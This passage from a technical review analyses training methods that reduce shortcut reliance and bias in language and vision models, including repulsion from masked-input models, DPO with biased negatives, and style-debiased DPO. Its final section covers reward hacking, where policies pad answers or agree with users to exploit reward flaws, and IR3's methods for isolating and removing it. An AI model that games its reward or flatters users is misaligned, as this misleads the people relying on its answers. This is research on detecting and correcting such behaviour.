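PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%. Wang and colleagues also examined 60 questions on which the GRPO model had made a perception error. PAPO's model answered 41% correctly, repeated a perception error on 24%, and made another kind of error on 25%. Some of this recovery is probably luck. The GRPO model got all 60 wrong, but if it samples its responses at random, as it did in the benchmark tests, it would get some right on a second try. Running it again on the same questions would show how many.

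### The printed KL estimate

PAPO estimates its KL divergence with GRPO's formula, r − log r − 1. Here r should be π_mask/π_θ, but Wang and colleagues print it the other way up, as π_θ/π_mask. The average of the printed estimate is then

$$\left(\sum_y\frac{\pi_\theta(y)^2}{\pi_{mask}(y)}-1\right)-D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{mask})$$

The part in brackets is the chi-squared divergence, which weights large ratios much more heavily than the KL does. For a token with probability 0.9 when the picture is visible and 0.1 when it is masked, the usual estimate is 0.11 + 2.20 − 1 = 1.31, while the printed one is 9 − 2.20 − 1 = 5.80.

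The gradients differ more. The usual estimator multiplies the push on this token by 0.89, close to its limit of 1. The printed version multiplies it by 8, and by 899 if the masked probability falls to 0.001. If the released code follows the printed formula, a PAPO weight of 0.02 is far stronger than the same weight with the usual estimator, and PAPO's instability would be less surprising. If the inversion is only an error in the paper, the earlier analysis of the usual estimator applies. Anyone reusing PAPO's weights should check the code first.

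### How PAPO collapses

As the repulsion weight increased, the 3B model's average accuracy rose from 48.6% at 0.005 to 49.3% at 0.01 and 49.9% at 0.02. At 0.04 it dropped to 34.4%, below GRPO's 47.9%. The 7B model collapsed at a lower weight, 0.02, unless it had extra regularisation.

The collapsed model tended to start on the problem and then drift into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, rated its responses about 18% less relevant than the GRPO model's. During the collapse, more and more tokens hit the upper clipping limit, and entropy rose in both the normal and the masked policy.

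The rise in entropy is more consistent with the usual estimator than with exact KL repulsion, which favours a single response. A simpler explanation may be that PAPO's bias model shares its weights with the policy, whereas VideoThinker's is frozen. Nothing in PAPO's printed objective stops training from changing the masked predictions, so the model can increase the distance by getting worse at predicting text when the picture is masked. It could do this by spreading its masked predictions over many tokens, and because the weights are shared, the incoherence could easily carry over into its normal responses.

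Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on the 7B model at a weight of 0.02. Penalising only the masked policy's entropy delayed the collapse. The other three prevented it:

| Remedy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no repulsion | 58.8 |
| PAPO with stronger attraction to the reference model | 60.4 |
| PAPO with a penalty on the normal policy's entropy | 61.1 |
| PAPO with a penalty on both entropies | 61.7 |

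The double penalty prevented collapse with a coefficient of 0.03 or 0.05, but with 0.01 the model still collapsed late in training. At a repulsion weight of 0.04, the model collapsed with every double penalty tested. Without the attraction to the reference model, it collapsed even at a repulsion weight of 0.02.

PAPO's entropy penalty may also work for a different reason than its name suggests. PAPO computes each "entropy" from the log-probability of the sampled tokens. The normal policy generated those tokens, so for the masked policy the quantity measures how well it predicts the normal policy's response rather than its own entropy. Penalising poor prediction pulls the two policies back together, so part of the benefit may come from weaker repulsion.

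### Repelling only where the picture matters

PAPO applies repulsion to every token of every response, including wrong responses. Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) object in *CPPO* that this can reinforce misreadings. If the radius in the example is 5, the wrong answer "7" may still depend heavily on the picture, and PAPO rewards that dependence.

CPPO uses two altered copies of each picture. One loses most of its information, either because a mask covers 80% of it or because only a 30% crop remains. The other gets a mild change, such as a small rotation or a shift in colour, that leaves the content readable. The program measures how much the model's uncertainty about each token grows with the first copy, and keeps the half of the tokens where it grows most. For those tokens, the model minimises

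$$\log\left(1+e^{(D_+-D_-)/\tau}\right)$$

where D₊ is the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction to its prediction with the mildly changed picture, D₋ is the divergence to its prediction with the depleted one, and τ is 0.1. The loss can't go below zero, so distance eventually stops paying. At the paper's overall weight of 0.02, the push away from the depleted version starts at 0.1 when the two distances are equal, five times PAPO's usual weight. It falls below 0.02 once D₋ exceeds D₊ by 0.22 nats, and practically vanishes by one nat.

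CPPO also applies the contrastive loss only to responses with a positive advantage. When every response in a group earns the same reward, no response has a positive advantage and the loss is off, so repulsion never acts without a reward to restrain it.

With CPPO, the 3B model averaged 40.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.8% with GRPO. The 7B model averaged 48.2%, compared with 46.7%. CPPO took 39% longer to train than GRPO, but extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. When GRPO's training was doubled, the 3B model reached 39.5% on four of the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% with CPPO.

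In a smaller experiment on geometry problems, Rezaei and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time. GRPO alone averaged 34.7% on four benchmarks. Adding the contrastive loss on all tokens barely changed the average, to 35.0%. Restricting the loss to picture-dependent tokens raised it to 36.6%, and restricting it further to above-average responses raised it to 38.6%. The method still scored 35.2% with a weight of 0.04, which supports the case for a bounded loss.

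These runs can't show how much of the benefit comes from repulsion. Every version with the contrastive loss also pulls the model towards its predictions for the mildly changed picture, which could help by making it less sensitive to irrelevant details. PAPO's experiments lend this some support. NoisyRollout, which trains on some responses the model wrote while looking at moderately distorted pictures, has no repulsive term, yet it raised the 3B model from 47.9% to 50.6%, more than PAPO did. Combining the two methods raised it to 51.9%.

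Rezaei and colleagues also tested PAPO and found almost no benefit over GRPO. PAPO scored 38.1% against GRPO's 37.8% with the 3B model, and 46.8% against 46.7% with the 7B model. Researchers have little incentive to make a rival method look good, but the main reason for the smaller gain may be that this study's benchmarks leave out the counting test that supplied much of PAPO's original gain.

### A sweep that starts at zero

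The cleanest test of repulsion is in *Perception Without Engagement* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where a model reads a list of events from a video and picks the ones that caused the last event. The researchers first tested 17 existing models, which chose 33.9% of the true causes on average. When they added invented causes that sounded more likely than the real ones, the average fell to 3.8%. (The paper's text gives 2.4%, but its individual scores average 3.8%.) When they replaced the video with blank frames, 15 of the 17 models matched the original causes more often than they had with the video. The models could describe the videos well, so they seem to have seen the evidence but mostly not used it.

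Their remedy, ADPO, adds to GRPO

$$\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid V)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde V)]\big)$$

where V is the video, Ṽ is a corrupted copy, and sg means that the gradient does not flow through the corrupted side. This removes the direct incentive to make the masked predictions worse, though the shared weights still let them drift. Liang and colleagues call the corrupted side a "prior-only" teacher, meaning one that relies on background knowledge alone. The name overstates it. They corrupt the video at a ratio of 0.2, by shuffling frames, masking part of each frame or blanking some frames, so the teacher still sees a good deal. Shuffling worked best.

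The researchers then varied the weight on Qwen3-VL-8B with everything else fixed. A weight of zero is plain GRPO. The second column of the table gives the share of true causes the model found. The last three columns show, for questions it had answered correctly, how often it switched to invented causes and how often it kept its answer when shown a fake or blank video instead. Lower is better in those three.

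| Weight λ | True causes found | Switched to invented causes | Kept answer, fake video | Kept answer, blank video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 41.3 | 52.1 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| 0.001 | 41.7 | 50.4 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| 0.005 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.01 | 43.1 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 43.1 |
| 0.02 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 48.6 | 44.8 |
| 0.03 | 40.8 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 48.7 |
| 0.04 | 36.2 | 50.3 | 56.4 | 53.2 |

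All four measures improve steadily up to 0.01 and then get worse. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, and the main results are averages over three runs. This is good evidence that the repulsive term itself reduced reliance on the text, which VideoThinker's experiments did not measure directly.

This success is narrower than it looks, though, because ADPO trains a model to respond differently when its video changes, and the last two columns measure almost exactly that. Some of the changed answers were improvements. With a blank video, the model correctly answered "none of them" 32.0% of the time, up from 20.8% with GRPO. When the list included the tempting invented causes, the model was less likely to be completely misled by them, but it found 4.2% of the true causes, no more than the GRPO model did.

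When a response is right by guesswork, the reward encourages it while repulsion discourages it. Liang and colleagues argue that this conflict is harmless because the reward acts on the sampled token and repulsion on the rest of the distribution. That can't be quite right, since the sampled token is part of the distribution. They also cite this conflict when explaining the decline at 0.03.

### Choosing what to hide

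In PAPO's experiments, hiding 60% to 80% of the picture from the bias model worked best. A completely black picture gave the 3B model an average of 48.5%, compared with 49.3% for 60% masking (apparently at the same weight) and 47.9% for GRPO. The black picture also led to earlier collapse. Masking random patches worked better than masking patches that a separate vision model had picked out as important.

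These gaps are small and come from single runs, but Wang and colleagues' explanation makes sense. When the bias model gets a black picture, the primary model can move away from it by using anything in the image, relevant or not. A partly masked picture still gives the bias model the general scene, so the remaining difference is more likely to concern details that matter for the answer. Nam and colleagues' weighting needed a bias model that followed the shortcut closely, but a repulsive term seems to need one that resembles the primary model in everything except access to the evidence.

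*CFPO* (Counterfactual Policy Optimization, 2026) leaves the image unchanged and hides information inside the network. In each attention layer, where information passes from image tokens to text tokens, CFPO finds connections more than two standard deviations stronger than the average. It replaces what those connections carry with the average over all image tokens, then repels the policy from the resulting predictions. The KL term is the same as PAPO's, including the inverted ratio in the printed formula.

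On ten benchmarks with the 3B model, GRPO averaged 53.9%, PAPO 54.6% and CFPO 55.3%. With DAPO as the base algorithm instead of GRPO, the averages were 55.6% for DAPO alone, 57.2% for PAPO and 58.5% for CFPO. Both repulsive methods also used an entropy penalty in the DAPO runs, so the GRPO comparison better isolates the effect of repulsion.

The most informative runs in *CFPO* change only the replacement. Adding noise gave 55.0%, nearly as good as inserting the image average. Inserting the average over text tokens gave 53.9%, the same as GRPO. Whether repulsion from a damaged copy of the model helps therefore depends on the kind of damage.

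*CV-OPD* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses a negative teacher, but in distillation rather than reinforcement learning. There, a student model writes a response and a teacher supplies better probabilities for each token. In an earlier method, Vision-OPD, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. *CV-OPD* reports a test of the Vision-OPD model with that part covered at test time. When it was covered with noise, the model still answered 48.7% of questions correctly, compared with 42.9% before distillation. With black masking, it scored 43.5%, compared with 42.4% before. The second gap is tiny, but the first suggests that distillation taught the student to produce answers without the evidence.

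CV-OPD adds a negative teacher, which sees a close-up of an irrelevant part of the same picture, and the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ \mu+D_{JS}(\pi,\tau^+)-D_{JS}(\pi,\tau^-)\big)$$

where π is the student, τ⁺ and τ⁻ are the positive and negative teachers, and D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The loss reaches zero once the student is closer to the positive teacher by the margin μ, so the push stops there. For a given token, its direction depends on which teacher rates the token higher. If both teachers expect "the" with probability 0.9, the loss leaves "the" alone. This is a neat way to spare the ordinary grammar that plain repulsion can penalise.

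The method also has a gate, which restricts the loss to tokens where the student disagrees most with the positive teacher and drops questions that the student never answers correctly. Over six benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter student averaged 75.9% with Vision-OPD, 76.8% with the gate alone, 76.9% with the new loss alone and 78.2% with both. As with CPPO, no run separates the effect of the push away from the negative teacher from that of the pull toward the positive one. But when the negative teacher was given a black picture, the student averaged 76.8%, the same as with the gate alone. This agrees with PAPO's result for black pictures, although PAPO uses a quite different kind of training.

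### Compared with a trained bias model

A masked-input bias model needs no training stage, sorted examples or second set of weights, but it does need an extra pass through the network for every response. The extra pass made each PAPO training step 19% slower for the 3B model and 42% slower for the 7B model, while CV-OPD added about 10% to Vision-OPD's training time.

The masked version also changes along with the policy. If the policy learns a new way of guessing from the text during training, the masked version learns it too, and repulsion can discourage it. VideoThinker's frozen bias model would not capture it. But the masked version can also change in unhelpful ways, as PAPO's collapse suggests.

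Repulsion showed no sign of harming a model's answers to questions that don't need the picture. PAPO tested this by attaching pictures of random noise to text-only questions. The 3B model's accuracy was 39.3% with GRPO and 40.7% with PAPO, and the 7B model's was 50.8% with GRPO and 50.6% with PAPO.

The more serious limit is that masking exposes only shortcuts that still work without the input, such as guessing from the text. VideoThinker's shortcut is to describe the video, which a model can't do without watching it. Repelling a policy from its own behaviour with a masked CLEVRER video would reward it for using the video, and so would reward it for describing the collisions.

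One benchmark in *CFPO*, C-VQA-Real, comes close to testing this, because its questions are about what would be true of a real scene if something about it were different. PAPO scored 63.8% with GRPO, the same as GRPO alone, and 65.1% with DAPO, compared with 65.3% for DAPO alone. CFPO scored somewhat higher, at 64.2% with GRPO and 67.4% with DAPO, although the DAPO version again included an entropy penalty that plain DAPO lacked.

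For CLEVRER, the input to hide would be the condition in the question. A model given the whole video and only "Which event will happen?" has to describe what the video shows, even without training. Instead of training a bias model, Wu and colleagues could have deleted the condition when computing the repulsive term and repelled the policy from its own answer to the shortened question. None of the five methods does this. It would require one extra pass per response and enough knowledge of the shortcut to choose which words to delete.

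## Biased answers used as negative examples

A bias model's responses can serve as negative examples, each paired with a better response to the same prompt. This is simpler than repelling a policy from the bias model's probabilities, because the bias model can generate all its responses before training starts and needn't stay in memory.

### How the loss pushes and pulls

The usual method for training on such pairs is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. Take a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. DPO compares how far training has moved each one's log-probability from its value under a frozen reference model, and calls the difference the margin:

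$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-|x)}$$

The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant that controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. (It isn't the repulsion weight that CDPO calls β.) To reduce the loss, training moves the policy in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big]$$

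This pulls the policy towards the chosen response and pushes it away from the rejected one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is zero and the factor in front is β/2, as Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, point out. The factor then shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1 it is 0.05 at the start, 0.012 at a margin of 20 nats and 0.0007 at 50 nats. A raw KL term has no such brake and keeps rewarding extra distance. (Leaving out the chosen response turns DPO's loss into the forgetting loss described earlier, apart from a constant factor.)

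Using DPO to train against a shortcut requires rejected responses that follow the shortcut. For CLEVRER's cube question, the chosen response could work out the cylinder's path, while the rejected one describes the video and guesses. *BiasDPO* (2024) is an early example of this approach for social bias. It uses a biased completion as the rejected response and a less biased one as the chosen response.

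DPO's weakness is that its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 60, the margin is 50 and the loss is nearly zero. But the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to responses that appear in neither half of the data.

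### Irrelevant facts about a teacher

Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, get a biased model by adding irrelevant information to the prompt, rather than by hiding the evidence as the masked-input methods do. They asked language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of American mathematics lessons that experts had already scored. Each prompt also contained a sentence about the teacher or the user, for example that the teacher had taught mathematics for over ten years or had never taught it before. A model's *sensitivity* is the average difference between its ratings with the flattering sentence and the unflattering one.

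The models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models with three to eight billion parameters. According to the abstract, irrelevant context moved ratings by up to 1.48 points on a seven-point scale. Gemini's ratings moved by that amount depending on whether the teacher had taken university classes in mathematics and how to teach it. In the full results, GPT-5's ratings moved further, by 2.82 points, depending on whether the user claimed that they would give the lesson the highest or the lowest rating.

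Prompting didn't reliably help. When Nam and Demszky instructed GPT-5 to consider only relevant information, its sensitivity to the teacher's experience rose from 0.37 to 0.45 for classroom management and fell from 0.41 to 0.39 for instructional support. Asking for written reasoning generally worked better, but it sometimes made things worse, possibly because the irrelevant sentence also affects the reasoning. For example, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model praised the methods used to manage a class when the prompt described the teacher as experienced, but wrote that the same class "quickly becomes disorganized" when the prompt described the teacher as a novice.

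Their method, Debiasing-DPO, turns this into training data:

1. Ask the model to assess a transcript with the irrelevant sentence in the prompt, and use its reasoning as the rejected response.
2. Ask again without the sentence, and use that reasoning as the chosen response.
3. Train the model with DPO to prefer the neutral reasoning even when the sentence is present.
4. Add an ordinary supervised loss that trains the model to predict the expert's rating.

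Nam and Demszky trained the four open models only on sentences about experience and tested them on new sentences on the same subject. The table gives sensitivity and rank correlation with the experts' ratings for instructional support. A rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the lessons in the same order as the experts, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Sensitivity: untrained | Supervised only | Debiasing-DPO | Correlation: untrained | Supervised only | Debiasing-DPO |
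|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Sensitivity to the irrelevant sentence fell by 84% on average, and by at least 81% for every model. The reported 52% gain in accuracy is much less reliable, because it is an average of relative changes in correlation and most of it comes from the Llama 8B model, whose correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.21. The other three models gained 16% on average. Supervised training alone raised the Llama 8B model's correlation more, to 0.29, but also made it five times as sensitive to the irrelevant sentence. Rating errors shrank for three models and grew for Qwen2.5-7B.

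Nam and Demszky also tried two standard forms of DPO, which compared ratings without the reasoning and had no supervised loss. The chosen response was the expert's rating in one form and the rating the model gave without the irrelevant sentence in the other. Five of the eight resulting models gave every transcript the same rating. Such a model is useless but has a sensitivity of zero, so a low sensitivity score means little without an accuracy score. The supervised loss is probably what prevented this collapse in Debiasing-DPO, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because Debiasing-DPO also adds the reasoning.

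The training also reduced sensitivity to related subjects (formal education, certification and educational attainment) in 11 of 12 cases, but it didn't carry over reliably to flattery of the user. Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity to the user's own rating rose from 3.22 to 3.83, and the Llama 8B model's sensitivity to whether the user was the teacher in the transcript rose from 0.06 to 0.62. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that DPO aimed at gender bias in three models with seven or eight billion parameters improved the aggregate scores but noticeably affected fairness on untargeted attributes.

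### Reasoning written to be biased

A stereotype, or a habit of counting shared words, is harder to add and remove than an irrelevant sentence, so *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write biased reasoning. GPT-4o first received the question and the right answer, and wrote a chain of reasoning that ignored stereotypes and other shortcuts. It then rewrote the chain to reach a particular wrong answer by relying on a named shortcut, such as "Assume doctors are male".

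This produced 15,388 pairs. Some came from BBQ and UnQover, two question sets that test for social stereotypes. Others came from MNLI and HANS, where the shortcut is word overlap, and from comparisons of chatbot answers, where a judge may favour an answer because it is longer or appears in a certain position.

C2PO has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. If m is the sound chain's score minus the biased chain's, the loss is

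$$-\lambda\log\sigma(m)+(1-\lambda)\max(0,\ \delta-m)^2$$

where λ balances the two terms and δ is the margin that the training aims for. The first term resembles DPO's loss. The second adds a push that is strongest when the model prefers the biased chain and disappears once m reaches δ. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 1, for example, the two terms push with strengths of 0.25 and 1 at m = 0, 0.19 and 0.5 at m = 0.5, and 0.13 and 0 at m = 1.

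Feng and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that DPO stops learning as soon as the model ranks the pair correctly. In this example, the DPO-like term still has more than half its initial strength at m = 1. C2PO's lack of a reference model may be the more useful difference. DPO starts with the same push on every pair, even if the model already ranks the sound chain far above the biased one, whereas C2PO pushes hardest where the model ranks the biased chain higher.

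The table compares C2PO with DPO and with CPO, a preference method designed for machine translation. The models are Llama-2-13B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Lower bias scores are better, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and method | BBQ | BBQ bias score | HANS | StereoSet | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 50.4 | 5.6 | 57.9 | 41.8 | 50.7 |
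| Llama, CPO | 86.8 | 5.8 | 85.7 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| Llama, C2PO | 97.5 | 3.6 | 95.9 | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| Qwen, DPO | 91.2 | 8.8 | 51.2 | 33.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen, CPO | 95.2 | 7.6 | 96.9 | 60.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, C2PO | 99.3 | 1.7 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 50.1 |

C2PO does best on BBQ and HANS, but its training data included other questions from both. The classifiers tested on HANS in 2019 had trained only on MNLI, so they had not seen HANS questions before. A model trained on HANS may only have learned what its questions look like. CPO's 96.9% with the Qwen model also suggests that the training pairs matter more than the extra term, assuming CPO used the same pairs.

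The BBQ scores also call for caution. They come from questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is always that the answer can't be determined. A model that had learned to give this response to every BBQ question, whatever its content, would get a perfect score, much as a constant rating gets a perfect sensitivity score. Scores on BBQ's answerable questions would help rule this out.

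StereoSet and WinoBias, which also concern stereotypes, were not in the training data. On StereoSet, C2PO beats CPO by 3.2 points with Llama, and the two methods tie with Qwen. Every method scores about 50% on WinoBias, which looks like guessing between two options.

Feng and colleagues tested general ability after adding C2PO to four other training methods on a seven-billion-parameter model. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by between 1.5 and 7.3 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within a point in three cases and fell from 51.6% to 46.8% in the fourth. So the training doesn't seem to harm mathematical reasoning, though it may sometimes reduce knowledge.

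The biased chains contribute to the method, since removing the part that uses them raised the bias score from 7.0 to 9.8 in one experiment. Removing the squared term raised it to 8.1. But every rejected chain ends in a wrong answer, so the model can learn to avoid these chains without learning anything about the shortcut. A useful control would use rejected chains that reach the same wrong answers through ordinary mistakes.

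Formatting may be an even easier way to tell the chains apart. Feng and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to mark off the reasoning and box the final answer when it writes sound chains, but they ask only for a rewritten chain when it writes the biased version. If the rewrites dropped the box, a model could lower its loss by learning to box its answers.

### Formatting in place of correctness

The main hazard of training on pairs is that DPO rewards any feature that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, whether or not the trainers care about it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studied this hazard in a popular method for making preference data, which takes the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a smaller model of the same family. No one has to judge the responses, because the larger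 model's are usually better.

Suppose a feature appears in a share p₊ of the larger model's responses and a share p₋ of the smaller model's. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the pair, can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_+-p_-|$$

Suppose the larger model solves 80% of a set of school mathematics problems and the smaller one solves 60%. Suppose also that the larger model puts hash signs before its final answer 95% of the time and the smaller one does so 5% of the time. Correctness then identifies the chosen response 60% of the time, while the hash signs identify it 95% of the time. If both models answer 12, the hash signs may be the main thing DPO can learn from. If 12 is correct and only the smaller model gets it, DPO trains the policy towards a wrong answer with hash signs. More data from the same two models wouldn't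 help, because these percentages would stay the same.

Real pairs can be just as lopsided. Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K problems, such as bold text and hash signs, but not the responses' length or content. The classifier ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

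They then trained a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-1B, on the same prompts with different responses. Training on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on responses from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Across their experiments, models trained on single pairs did become much better at telling the chosen responses from the rejected ones, but this didn't help them on the benchmarks.

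Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect. They did draw responses from nine models without a judge. This raised the average gain for three of the four trained models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B, but the judged data remained better.

Having a judge rank the pairs doesn't remove the hazard either. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on pairs ranked by an ordinary reward model made Gemma2's answers about 16% longer and increased its use of bold text by 43%.

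Taking rejected responses from a bias model and chosen responses from another model produces a single-pair dataset of this kind. Debiasing-DPO is better protected because the same model writes both responses, and the prompts differ by only one sentence. Most systematic differences between the responses should come from that sentence.

### Rejected responses that are right

Yamamoto and Kawahara ran into a related problem when teaching models new facts. They first trained a model on documents containing the facts, then used DPO to help it recall them. The chosen response to each question was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own. But the model already knew many of the facts, so on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, 85% of the rejected responses were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones mainly in length and wording.

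Style-Debiased DPO uses another language model to check each rejected response, which the model being trained wrote. If the response is wrong, training uses the pair as usual. If it is right, training reverses the pair and prefers that response. When a share p of the rejected responses is wrong, the reversed pairs get a weight of p/(1 − p), so that their effect on style cancels that of the other pairs.

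Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate this with five pairs, two that differ in fact and style and three that differ only in style. Ordinary DPO learns two units of fact and five of style. With p = 0.4, the weight is 2/3, so the style pushes sum to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 and the two units of fact remain. The cancellation is exact only on average, at the start of training, and if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

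On AToKE, the model answered 88.5% of questions correctly before DPO, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% after the style-debiased version. These results come from one random seed, but the gaps are large, and ordinary DPO also reduced accuracy in two other models. On QuALITY, a test about long stories, the style-debiased version raised accuracy from 56.2% to an average of 58.6% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

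One control is weaker than the paper suggests. QuALITY accuracy was 59.2% with the reversal and 55.8% without it, but the second run also used twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the full method scored 56.6%, so the reversal accounts for only about 0.8 points of the 3.4-point difference.

Performance can fall, as it did on AToKE, when a bias model supplies the rejected responses, because its answers to bias-aligned questions are right. Reversing the preference pairs for those questions would be a poor remedy because it would train the primary model to prefer reasoning that follows the shortcut. Taking rejected responses only from questions where the bias model is wrong would avoid the problem, but C2PO's results show that much of the effect can then come from the rejected answer being wrong.

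### A merely weaker model

In *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid a model that has no particular shortcut and is simply less capable. They start from ordinary distillation, in which the student's reward for each token of its response is

$$R_t=\log\pi_{teacher}(y_t)-\log\pi_{student}(y_t)$$

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. Hwang and colleagues keep this reward but let a weaker model write some or all of the responses. Suppose the weaker model gives a bad token a probability of 30%, the student 1% and the teacher 0.1%. In a hundred tries, the student would produce the token about once and the weaker model about 30 times. The reward is ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ −2.3 each time the token appears, so training penalizes it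 about 30 times as often when the weaker model writes the responses. The reward reaches zero when the student's probability matches the teacher's, so training does not keep pushing the student away from the weaker model indefinitely.

The table shows the models' average scores when they answer without reasoning at length first. The weaker models were Qwen3-0.6B for the smaller student and Qwen3-1.7B for the larger one.

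| Student | Subject | Untrained | Ordinary distillation | With weaker model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 35.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Code | 12.3 | 27.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 46.8 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 24.9 | 40.2 | 51.1 |

For the smaller student, these gains came from training entirely on the weaker model's responses. The gains were much smaller when the students reasoned at length before answering (2.0 points for the smaller student and 1.1 for the larger). Hwang and colleagues also found that degrading the student's own responses helped, though less than using a separate weaker model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on the teacher's corrections to poor responses of any kind.

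Repulsion from a negative model can evidently improve general performance even if that model doesn't follow a specific shortcut. VideoThinker's run with repulsion from VideoRFT-3B is further evidence of this. But Hwang and colleagues didn't test whether their method removes any particular shortcut, and it could do so only where the weaker model follows the shortcut more than the teacher does.

They also had a teacher to score every token. Curci and colleagues had no teacher and used weaker models' responses as the rejected half of each DPO pair, and OLMo2-1B did not improve on average. DPO treats the whole rejected response as bad, including the parts that are fine. CDPO has no teacher either, and its reward for right answers doesn't identify which part of a response went wrong. Without a teacher, the choice of negative matters more, because the primary model has to learn what to avoid from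 the contrast with the negative.

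## Reward hacking: penalising a learned exploit or isolating it

In most of the examples so far, the reward is sound, so questions on which the shortcut fails can correct a policy that relies on it. In reward hacking, a policy scores highly in a way the designers didn't intend, for instance by agreeing with whatever the user believes. The reward then can't correct the policy, because the shortcut exploits a flaw in the reward itself and is rewarded every time.

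Researchers often respond to reward hacking by penalising the exploits they know about, which resembles repulsion from a bias model. The opposite approach lets the policy learn the exploit in a separate set of parameters, which researchers delete after training. None of this work uses a repulsive KL term, so it is related to the two-stage recipe but doesn't test it directly.

### Splitting a reward into clean and hacking parts

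In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy learns to score well with that model. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may favour length, and the policy will pad its answers. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find and repair such flaws after training. They assume they can sample responses from the policy before and after RLHF but can't see the reward model.

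They first train a network to pick out the RLHF model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. If the network does this as well as possible, its score for a response y is

$$R(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{after}(y|x)}{\pi_{before}(y|x)}+c(x)$$

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio is the same quantity that a KL divergence between the two models averages. Repelling a policy from the RLHF model would therefore push it away from everything RLHF had taught it, good and bad. IR3 tries to separate the two first.

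To separate the hacking part of the score from the clean part, a second network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active in any one response. Beigi and colleagues then need a small set of responses, about 100 to 500, already identified as hacked. They assign a feature to the hacking part if it raises the score on these responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. Suppose a feature for restating the same point usually adds 0.1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 on hacked responses. That is four standard deviations above its usual average, so the feature goes into the hacking part. A feature for answering the question might usually add 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and add 1.2 on hacked responses. It contributes more than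 the first feature but is only half a standard deviation above its usual average, so it stays in the clean part.

The paper offers four ways to use the split, all starting from the model that has already learned to hack:

- Method A trains the policy on the clean part alone.
- Method B trains it on the clean part minus a multiple of the hacking part.
- Method C trains it on the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original value. The penalty grows when the policy exceeds the ceiling and shrinks when it doesn't.
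- Method D samples 16 responses per prompt, picks the one that scores best under method B's reward, discards it if its hacking part is still too large, and trains the model to imitate what remains.

The first three also include a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the RLHF model.

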